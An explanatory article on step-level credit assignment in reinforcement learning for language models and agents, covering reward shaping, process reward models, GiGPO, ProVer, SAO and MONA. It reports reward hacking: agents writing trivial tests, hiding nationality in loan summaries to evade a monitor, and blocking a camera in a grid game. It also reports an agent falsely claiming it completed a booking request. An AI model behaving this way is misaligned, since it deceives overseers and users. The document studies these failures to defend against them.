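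[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

This is a telescoping sum, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. If every end state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₁), whatever the agent did. A loop back to the same state earns nothing when γ = 1.

For example, let γ = 1 and let Φ be a rough guess at the chance of success.

| Attempt | Φ at s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | Bonuses | Sum of bonuses | Final outcome | Total reward |
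|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.4 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fails | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | +0.3, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The successful attempt is still ahead by exactly 1. The same holds for any Φ, even a bad one, so the best policy with the bonus is the best policy without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

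The guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may never reach, and a misleading potential can slow learning down. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial Q-values. The bonuses therefore act as initial value estimates, which training has to correct if they are bad. Shaping also doesn't fix a final reward that measures the wrong thing.

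If a developer uses a PRM's score as Φ and does not set it to zero in end states, the bonuses sum to the last score minus the first, so the policy earns more reward by finishing in states that the PRM overrates.

Shaping would have no effect on basic GRPO. All attempts at a problem start from the same state, so shaping changes each attempt's total reward by the same −Φ(s₁), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. Shaping matters only if the method credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The three steps in the successful attempt above would then receive 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 1 each.

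Developers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack it.

### Rewarding progress

A natural choice of potential is the actual chance of success. The bonus is then the change in that chance from one step to the next, which Setlur and colleagues call progress. When a step only adds text to a solution, this change equals the step's advantage. At the end the chance is 1 or 0, so the successful attempt above would earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.6. These sum to 0.7, the final outcome minus the chance at the start. The end state has a nonzero potential here, which is harmless because it equals the final outcome.

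Rewarding progress also penalizes the empty replies, which a PRM that checks for errors would miss because they contain none. If the chance of success was 30% and the policy ends with "Thank you," the chance falls to zero and the step gets a reward of −0.3.

Setlur and colleagues found that search guided by scorers trained to predict progress was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. They report that rewarding progress also helps exploration during training. But a learned scorer only estimates progress, and if its estimates are not differences of a single potential function, its errors may not cancel across steps. A policy can then learn to earn reward from those errors.

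### Is outcome supervision harder in principle?

PRMs have a poor record in training, but accurate step feedback might still help. A final result seems to hold far less information than a reward for every step. However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the disadvantage of training on final results alone is limited.

They consider a fixed set of recorded trajectories. With process supervision, the learner sees the true reward of each step. With outcome supervision, it sees only their sum, R, which lies between 0 and 1. Their method looks for a step reward function r̂ whose sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals, by least squares. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. For a policy π, let J(π) be its true expected total and Ĵ(π) its expected total according to r̂.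 With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of trajectories, |ℛ| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often that action in that state appears in the recorded data.

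Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each, the data contains random choices, and the new policy always takes the first action. That policy's trajectory is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common under the policy as in the data. But if earlier actions don't affect later states, each single action is only twice as common, so C is 2. Errors in r̂ can't consistently cancel out, with the first half of a trajectory scored too high and the second half too low, because many different first halves lead into the same state and combine with many different second halves.

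Outcome supervision is thus no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon," but those factors can be large. To keep the bound constant, N must grow in proportion to H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the data by 1,000. This is an upper limit, and the amount of data needed may be lower.

Jia and colleagues also show that when a developer can run continuations, the advantage function of any policy is safe to use as a step reward. For any policies π and μ, the advantages under μ that π collects add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ), the difference between the two policies' expected final outcomes. Since J(μ) is fixed, maximizing the expected sum of advantages maximizes the expected final outcome. Q-functions can fail as step rewards, and Jia and colleagues construct a case in which using them loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

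An invented example shows why. At the start, μ picks one of two routes at random. The steady route succeeds 60% of the time. The other depends on a third step that μ gets right only 30% of the time, but that a better policy could always get right.

| Route | Q at each step | Sum of Q | Advantage at each step | Sum of advantages | Success rate with the right third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 60% |
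| Difficult | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.15, 0, +0.7 | 0.55 | 100% |

Adding up Q-values counts the same good prospects three times, so it favors the route that looks good early. A developer who sums Monte Carlo labels as rewards runs this risk, because those labels estimate Q-values. PURE avoids a similar problem by not summing rewards. Another option is to use progress rewards, which are still summed but replace the Q-values with a different quantity.

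It is less clear how far the main theorem applies in practice. A language model's state normally includes everything written so far, so two different solutions never reach the same state. In their discussion of preference training, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. The two kinds of supervision may still be equally hard to learn from, but the bound guarantees little for either. The proof also covers only data collected in advance, whereas GRPO keeps generating new attempts.

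The theorem's process supervision also differs from the step labels that developers buy. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for every step before it, the theorem's process data adds nothing to the outcome data. A human label on the first wrong step does add information, because it identifies an error that may not show in the final answer. The theorem gives no reason to think such labels are worthless, and it assigns no value to sound reasoning that isn't part of the final outcome.

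### When the reasoning is the final outcome

A mathematical proof depends on sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. DeepSeek returned to proofs ten months after releasing R1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observes that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

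They trained a verifier, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

This reward let the verifier invent the errors it listed for a bad proof, as long as it gave the proof the right score. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

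The model that writes the proofs must also grade itself. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its own analysis)

If a proof is worthless, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for correctly scoring it 0 with a perfect analysis, and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. If the proof is worth 0.5, the model receives 0.62 for an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 for claiming perfection. Honesty increases the reward in both cases, but fixing the proof increases it more.

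DeepSeekMath-V2 depends on the kind of learned reward that the DeepSeek-R1 team avoided. Shao and colleagues kept it usable by retraining the verifier as the proofs improved, although DeepSeek had cited the burden of such retraining as a reason to avoid learned rewards. To label a new proof, they ran many verifier analyses and used other runs to check any reported errors. A proof got a low score if enough of the reported errors held up, and a 1 if none did. This procedure completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds.

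Human experts graded the model's competition solutions, so the evidence doesn't depend on the verifier's own scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. These results took a great deal of computing, because for each problem the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

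This strongly supports judging reasoning, but it gives less support for scoring individual steps. The verifier examines the steps but gives the whole proof a single score, and the team trained the proof writer with GRPO. A correct lemma in a failed proof therefore gets the same credit as the mistake that made the proof fail.

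## Step rewards for agents in household, shopping and search tasks

Researchers who study step credit for agents often use small simulated tasks, because a computer can check the result and run the same task thousands of times. ALFWorld is a text version of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent discovers what is in the room only by walking around and opening things, and it has at most 50 steps. WebShop simulates an online shop with 1.1 million products. The agent is told, for example, to buy a shirt in a certain color and size for under $40. It then searches, opens products, selects options and buys. Researchers have set the limit at 15 or 30 steps. In search question answering, the agent sends queries to a copy of Wikipedia and reads the results before it answers. Jung and colleagues allow it 30 turns.

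These tasks are far shorter than the 493-step expense claim, and a good agent doesn't need all the steps it is allowed. For example, one trained ALFWorld agent put a hot cup in a cabinet in nine steps.

### A successful attempt with 22 useless clicks

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of two attempts to buy a shirt on WebShop. In the successful attempt, six of the 28 steps had an effect: searching, opening the product, choosing "kelly green", "x-small" and "youth", and buying. In the other 22, the agent clicked on things that weren't buttons or on options it had already selected, and the page didn't change. In the failed attempt, which took five steps, the agent opened the same shirt and chose the right color and size, but bought it without choosing "youth".

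If these attempts belonged to a group of eight with two successes, GRPO would assign +0.75 to each of the 22 useless clicks and −0.25 to the correct choice of color in the failed attempt.

A group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal about the task, and such groups are common early in training. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

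### GiGPO compares actions from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same page or room and try different actions there. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which compares these actions to assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO groups all the actions that the attempts took from an identical state and gives each one a discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step between the action and the reward. The step credit is this return minus the average for that state. GiGPO adds it to the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

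In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. The credits below assume γ = 0.9 and a purchase one step after opening the right item.

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
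| Open the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong item still earns positive credit because the agent later recovered from the mistake. Monte Carlo labels in mathematics have the same weakness.

GiGPO's comparison of actions at each state resembles a small randomized trial, because the policy picks its actions partly by chance. But the comparison is confounded if the agent's memory affects both which action it picks and how likely it is to succeed. For example, the agent may reach the same spot in two attempts but have already seen the mug in cabinet 3 in only one of them. In that attempt, it is more likely to go to cabinet 3 and more likely to succeed, so GiGPO would credit going there even for an agent with no reason to. A later variant, HGPO, also uses the interaction history to group actions.

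Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 72.8% with GRPO and 86.1% with GiGPO. On WebShop, the rates were 56.8% and 67.4%. GiGPO's gains over GRPO were about as large for the 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the smaller model solved only about 5% of tasks, so most of the improvement came from training on final outcomes. Computing the step credit added only about half a second to a six-minute iteration.

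GiGPO can assign step credit only when states recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because untrained agents get stuck in loops. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. Such a lack of recurrence may be common in software work, where almost every edit produces files that no other attempt has produced.

### MileGPO tests its milestones

GraphGPO, a successor to GiGPO, merges all attempts at a task into one map of states. It gives an action more credit when the state it leads to is fewer steps from success. Qian and colleagues found that this rule gave equal credit to 54% of pairs of actions from the same state on ALFWorld, and 73% on WebShop.

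Their method, MileGPO, breaks ties with milestones and traps. Milestones are states that successful attempts passed through, and traps are states that only failed attempts reached, either several times or in several attempts. A milestone gets more weight if attempts that visit it succeed unusually often, and if many of the successful attempts visit it. MileGPO then checks whether an action that leads to the milestone makes progress:

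progress = reduction in distance to success + (success rate of attempts that visit the milestone − success rate of the group) − excess failure rate

The excess failure rate is how much more often attempts fail after this action than after the alternatives from the same state.

Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed at a task with a mug on a desk. One success goes straight to the desk, and the other opens an empty drawer first. No failed attempt visits either place. Going to the desk shortens the distance by one step, so its progress is 1 + (1 − 0.25) = 1.75. Opening the drawer doesn't shorten the distance, but its progress is 0 + (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. The drawer therefore remains a milestone, although a weaker one, because a single visit in an attempt that happened to succeed is enough to associate it with success.

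The shirt example has a similar problem. Qian and colleagues say their milestone weights correctly break a tie by giving more credit to the search in the successful attempt. The failed attempt searched for the wrong price range, but both searches listed the same $16.99 shirt, and both attempts opened it. The failed purchase differed only in lacking the "youth" option, so the extra credit seems to have gone to the wrong step.

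MileGPO trained better agents than GraphGPO. Using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, MileGPO reached 94.6% on ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training and 78.6% on WebShop, while GraphGPO reached 91.5% and 74.8%. When MileGPO used milestones without the weights or the progress check, it reached only 89.7% and 73.8%, slightly worse than with no milestones at all.

MileGPO's lead over GraphGPO is less certain than it looks. Qian and colleagues trained each method once, and the reported spread comes only from repeating the final test. On ALFWorld, the lead amounts to about four of the 134 test tasks. On WebShop, GraphGPO's originally reported score of 78.7% matches MileGPO's result.

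### DM-PRM asks a question about every step

GiGPO and MileGPO derive step credit from final outcomes, so they can extract little from a group in which every attempt fails. DM-PRM, the method of Fan and colleagues, uses a model's judgment instead. The model, Jev 1.13 from TypeSafe AI, answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each step, the researchers ask whether it made progress toward completing the task, given everything earlier in the attempt. If p is the probability of yes, the step credit is

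c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of all attempts at the task. The researchers multiply c by a weight and add it to the advantage from GRPO or another method. In one group where all eight attempts failed, the steps that opened the fridge and took the potato scored high, and steps without any effect scored near zero.

Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success in unseen ALFWorld rooms from 63.7% to 92.9%, compared with 86.6% for GiGPO. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The gains were only 2 to 6 points when DM-PRM was added to GraphGPO, which already assigns credit to individual steps. Scoring every step cost less than $20 per training run.

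On WebShop, the formula at first trained agents to search more and buy less. Untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so the decision model rated purchases low and searches high. Suppose μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. A search rated 0.8 gets +1.5, a bad purchase rated 0.2 gets −1.5, and a better purchase rated 0.4 gets −0.5. Training then discourages even the better purchase, although no attempt can succeed without buying something. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same type. If purchases average 0.3, the bad one gets −0.5 and the better one gets +0.5.

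The ratings may have been accurate in both versions. Even accurate step scores can make a bad reward if the developer compares the wrong steps.

Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple rule, which gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one, and 0 to the rest. The agent exploited the rule by looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. After 60 iterations it solved 5.2% of tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 26.4% for plain GRPO and 82.9% for DM-PRM. Each result comes from one training run.

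The paper's conclusion that step credit "need not be learned" is too strong. The decision model was itself trained, and Fan and colleagues don't know on what data. That data may have included ALFWorld and WebShop, which are popular benchmarks. The model's input also includes whether each attempt succeeded, although the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in its ALFWorld scores than success did.

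DM-PRM's credit is not potential-based shaping either, so it can change which policy is best. Each action receives only its own score, which avoids the harm that summed PRM scores caused in mathematics. But the training runs may have been too short for the agent to learn to exploit the scores. They lasted 150 iterations, and a math model trained on minimum PRM scores began to exploit them only after about 270.

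### ProVer checks a judge's guess with new attempts

ProVer, a method by Jung and colleagues, uses a model to locate a decisive action but not to decide how much credit it gets. The method considers only groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeeded. A model judge reads the shortest successful attempt, searches the failed ones for a common difficulty, and proposes a segment of up to four turns that overcame it. ProVer then estimates the segment's advantage by restoring the states just before and just after it and running eight continuations from each.

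Suppose two of eight attempts to put a hot mug in a cabinet succeed, so GRPO gives each successful attempt a credit of 0.75. Several failed attempts put the mug away cold, so the judge proposes the two turns in which a successful attempt went to the microwave and heated the mug. The new continuations turn out as follows.

| Starting point | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the segment | 2 of 8 | 25% |
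| Just after the segment | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |

The estimated advantage is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. ProVer adds this to the credit for those two turns, raising it to 1.125. The other turns in the attempt keep their credit of 0.75.

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.23, so the true advantage could be zero. ProVer also ignores negative estimates, which biases the bonus upward. If a segment makes no difference and half of all continuations succeed either way, the estimate will still be positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus will be about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. For the same reason, the share of proposals with a positive estimate, 62.5% on the search task, overstates how many segments were useful.

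Qwen3.5 models trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and search question answering had higher average success with ProVer than with GRPO. The average rose from 54.1% to 59.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 64.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used did not help, with averages of 53.6% and 59.8%.

The larger model scored 47.9% on WebShop and 47.0% on the search task when the judge chose the segments, compared with 42.4% and 42.8% when they were chosen at random. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge than GPT-5.4-mini, led to slightly worse agents on all three tasks.

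Jung and colleagues also tested whether the new continuations help enough to justify running them. They compared their method with CriticSearch, which uses the same judge model but turns its verdict on each action directly into credit. CriticSearch averaged 54.3% with the smaller model and 62.3% with the larger, so checking the judge against final outcomes added about 5 and 2 points, respectively. On WebShop, the two methods scored the same with the larger model.

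ProVer can't help when every attempt in a group fails, which is when DM-PRM is most useful. ProVer also never penalizes a mistake within a successful attempt.

### Restarting an agent and randomizing a patient

ProVer's test resembles the second randomization in a SMART. Both compare the final outcomes of different ways of continuing from a point partway through. The ADHD trial could not return a child to an earlier point, so its estimates average over different children with similar histories. ProVer runs 16 continuations of a single attempt, from just before and just after the segment. The agent, the task and everything that happened earlier are the same, so there are no differences between participants to balance out. ProVer's estimate applies only to that one situation, whereas a SMART helps doctors decide how to treat future patients.

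ProVer also uses a different control group from a SMART, which compares two specified treatments, such as a higher dose and added behavioral treatment. ProVer compares a segment with whatever the current policy would do from the same point, which may include the same actions. As the agent learns to heat the mug every time, the advantage of heating it therefore falls toward zero, even though the task still requires that step.

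In both Q-learning and ProVer, the value of a step depends on the decisions that follow it. Q-learning values a first treatment as if doctors will choose the best second one, while ProVer values a step as if the current policy will finish the task. ProVer therefore gives no credit to a step that would help only a more capable agent.

These methods require an environment that the developer can restore to an earlier state. An agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back, and a live website may have changed by the second attempt. Without a copy of the environment, a developer would have to randomize actions across many separate tasks, much as a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) randomizes patients.

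### A step score from ordinary post-training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a score that needs neither restarts nor labels. After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. This typically maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. In each state, the best policy under this objective is

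π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β × log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

Computing the right-hand side, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage, requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to an action. With β = 1, an action whose probability rose from 10% to 30% in training scores log 3, or about +1.1, while one whose probability fell from 20% to 5% scores about −1.4. The progress advantage differs slightly from the advantage that other methods estimate because Q and V include the penalty here.

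An earlier version of this idea used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but that works only if an action fully determines the next state. An agent's next state also depends on what a website or user does. Oh and colleagues show that the ratio still gives the advantage in this case.

The score was tested on five agent benchmarks, including WebShop, and four families of models. It was better than reward models trained for the purpose at identifying the best of eight attempts, and better than these models at predicting which attempts would fail. It was nearly as good as a method trained specifically to locate the step that caused a failure.

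The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which real training doesn't do. Post-training also changes a model's tone and formatting, so an action may become more likely for reasons unrelated to the task. Oh and colleagues warn that the two models should be neither too similar nor too different. They also chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which probably inflates the results. They tested the score only for selection, prediction and diagnosis, so the results don't show whether it would work as a training reward.

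### Z.ai's return to a learned critic

For GLM-5.2, a 2026 model for long coding tasks, the Chinese company Z.ai switched from GRPO back to PPO, which uses a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward. If the prediction rises after an action, the action gets positive credit. Later changes in the prediction also count, but more distant ones count less.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, SAO, and explains why training on groups of attempts works badly for long tasks. GRPO can't use any attempt until the slowest in its group has finished, and by then the policy that produced the others has changed. SAO trains on each attempt as soon as it ends. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2's attempts were also so long that Z.ai divided them into pieces, which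 are hard to average across a group.

The DeepSeek-R1 team had avoided critics because it is hard to predict the result of long reasoning from a partial response. Hou and colleagues responded by pretraining the critic on much more data, updating it twice for every policy update, and freezing part of it to keep training stable. They also made the critic skip text from the environment, since the agent isn't responsible for that text.

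SAO scored higher than an improved version of GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A 30-billion-parameter model, allowed up to 300 turns, fixed 23.0% of the bugs before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 bugs, which chance could explain. SAO was also about 4 points ahead on each of four math benchmarks.

It is unclear how much of this lead comes from better step credit. Each batch of 128 attempts covered 128 problems with SAO but only 16 with GRPO, and the greater variety may have helped SAO. The comparison also doesn't show how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2 itself, which has 750 billion parameters.

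Other results suggest that a critic helps only if it is good enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, PPO scored 54.4% and GRPO 72.8% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but PPO was slightly ahead with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 80.4% to 77.6%. *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduced SAO without the pretrained critic. This version did worse than GRPO on reasoning tasks and better on agent tasks, but it fell well behind early in training, before the critic had learned much.

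The developers of another coding model also chose PPO. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a critic can use information that the agent doesn't have, such as test results, and that PPO can penalize a single bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt.

### Different results for the same methods

Several of these papers report results for GRPO and GiGPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the figures differ widely.

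| Source | GRPO, ALFWorld | GiGPO, ALFWorld | GRPO, WebShop | GiGPO, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.1% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | 66.3% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO's developers, quoted by Qian and colleagues | 77.9% | 90.9% | 71.4% | 73.8% |

GiGPO beats GRPO by a wide margin on ALFWorld in every row. On WebShop, its advantage shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.5 as the GRPO result improves. Jung and colleagues, using newer models, found GiGPO about 5 points worse than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop. A large gain over GRPO may therefore partly reflect a weak GRPO run.

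Training time also matters. Qian and colleagues trained for 300 steps because GiGPO and GraphGPO were still improving at the end of their usual schedules. Fan and colleagues stopped at 150 steps, so some of DM-PRM's lead may come from faster learning rather than a better final agent. Faster learning is still valuable when attempts take a lot of time or compute.

The evidence is fairly strong that step credit helps small models learn short tasks. Several different methods beat GRPO on final success rate, a measure that the step scorer's errors can't inflate. But ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement because the 4-billion-parameter model already solved 94% of tasks with GRPO alone. A higher success rate also doesn't prove that a method credits the right steps, as the shirt example shows.

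Software tasks that take hours are a much harder test. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, reportedly built a Linux desktop in eight hours. This shows what the model can do, but a developer would need to train the same model with and without step credit to learn whether it helped. The closest comparison here is SAO's on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 300 turns.

### Checking the final state

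Step credit is of little use if the final outcome is wrong. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer asks an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. A grader that reads only the agent's last message might pass this run. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents, to catch such failures.

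With a reward based on the last message, GRPO would reinforce every step of that run, including the false report. GiGPO and ProVer would be worse, because they would give extra credit to the steps that most often led to a convincing message. A reward based on the booking record would be zero for the run, though it couldn't show which step went wrong. The ALFWorld and WebShop simulators provide this kind of check automatically. For real work, a developer has to decide which records each task should and shouldn't change.

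## Training on approval of each step without later results

GiGPO, MileGPO and ProVer use final outcomes to decide which steps deserve credit. A developer can instead have an overseer judge each step in advance and keep later results out of training. The main argument for this is safety, because an agent trained on results may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted.

### Ought's case for supervising process

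In a 2022 essay for Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should break a task into steps that people understand and judge each step on its merits. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though they had no results from similar telescopes.

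The essay gives two reasons for supervising process. Some tasks, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a policy, have no outcomes to train on, or none for decades. Also, outcome measures don't fully distinguish good results from ones that only look good. If compromising a sensor is the easiest way to get a high score, a capable enough system trained on the score will eventually do it. A system has less incentive to do this if people understand the role of each part and developers train each part only for that role.

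Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers will be tempted to abandon this approach, because training all the parts of a system together on one overall measure nearly always improves that measure. It also makes the parts lose their separate meanings. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. DeepSeek-R1, trained on final answers, is a later example.

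OpenAI made a similar safety claim in 2023, that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. But reinforcement learning normally credits each step with later rewards as well as its own, so an agent can gain from a step that looks acceptable but sets up an unwanted result.

### How MONA assigns credit

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove that gain. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step t with

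rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it with

rₜ + approvalₜ

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but its approval must not depend on the action's actual results. Training combines myopic optimization, which ignores later rewards, with approval that is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead.

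Q-learning uses recorded outcomes to estimate the later reward an action will lead to, whereas in MONA the overseer forecasts that reward and gives the forecast as approval. If the forecast equals the expected later reward under some policy, then rₜ + approvalₜ is that policy's Q-function.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs two or more coordinated steps. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and its reward for the program is the share of those tests that pass. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the credit for writing the tests is as follows.

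| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent toward easy tests. MONA removes that incentive, but it rewards thorough tests only if the overseer values thoroughness.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. The agent can still gain approval by making the action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing a program that handles only the known tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

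### Three experiments

The first two experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards, including a score for the first step. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the second step's reward toward the first step.

One task was the test-writing problem above, with 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A model judge scored ten tests per problem for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent from ordinary training was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests and lower on independent ones. This held across ten runs of each method. The setup was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers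 had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second task, the agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

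The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either agent's summaries. To find out why its score was higher, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This sharply lowered the ordinarily trained agent's score but not the MONA agent's. Ordinary training had taught the agent to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

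The penalty may not be what caused the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. An agent could therefore hide its reasoning even if its developer never penalized it for reasoning openly.

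The third task was a game on a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
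|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that always blocked the camera when training began. The agent unlearned this, so MONA must have changed which strategies were rewarded most, not just which ones the agent tried.

The overseer had a large advantage in this game, because its approval came from a policy that already played as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also designed all three tasks to make reward hacking possible. In a fourth task, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude, but the agents never settled on colluding. The experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but they can't show how often ordinary training creates that incentive.

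### How far ahead to look

In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the overseer's foresight by adding random noise to the approval. The agent did well optimizing only one step at a time when the approval was accurate. With noisier approval, it behaved as intended less consistently and needed to count rewards from more future steps to do well. Counting more steps also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent usually solved the task without blocking the camera when it counted rewards over an intermediate range of future steps.

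With no approval from an overseer, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it was less prone to reward hacking than with very noisy approval.

How far ahead the agent can safely look depends on how many steps the unwanted strategy takes. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A developer usually doesn't know how long the shortest unwanted strategy is, so they would have to guess low.

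### Approval must not come from results

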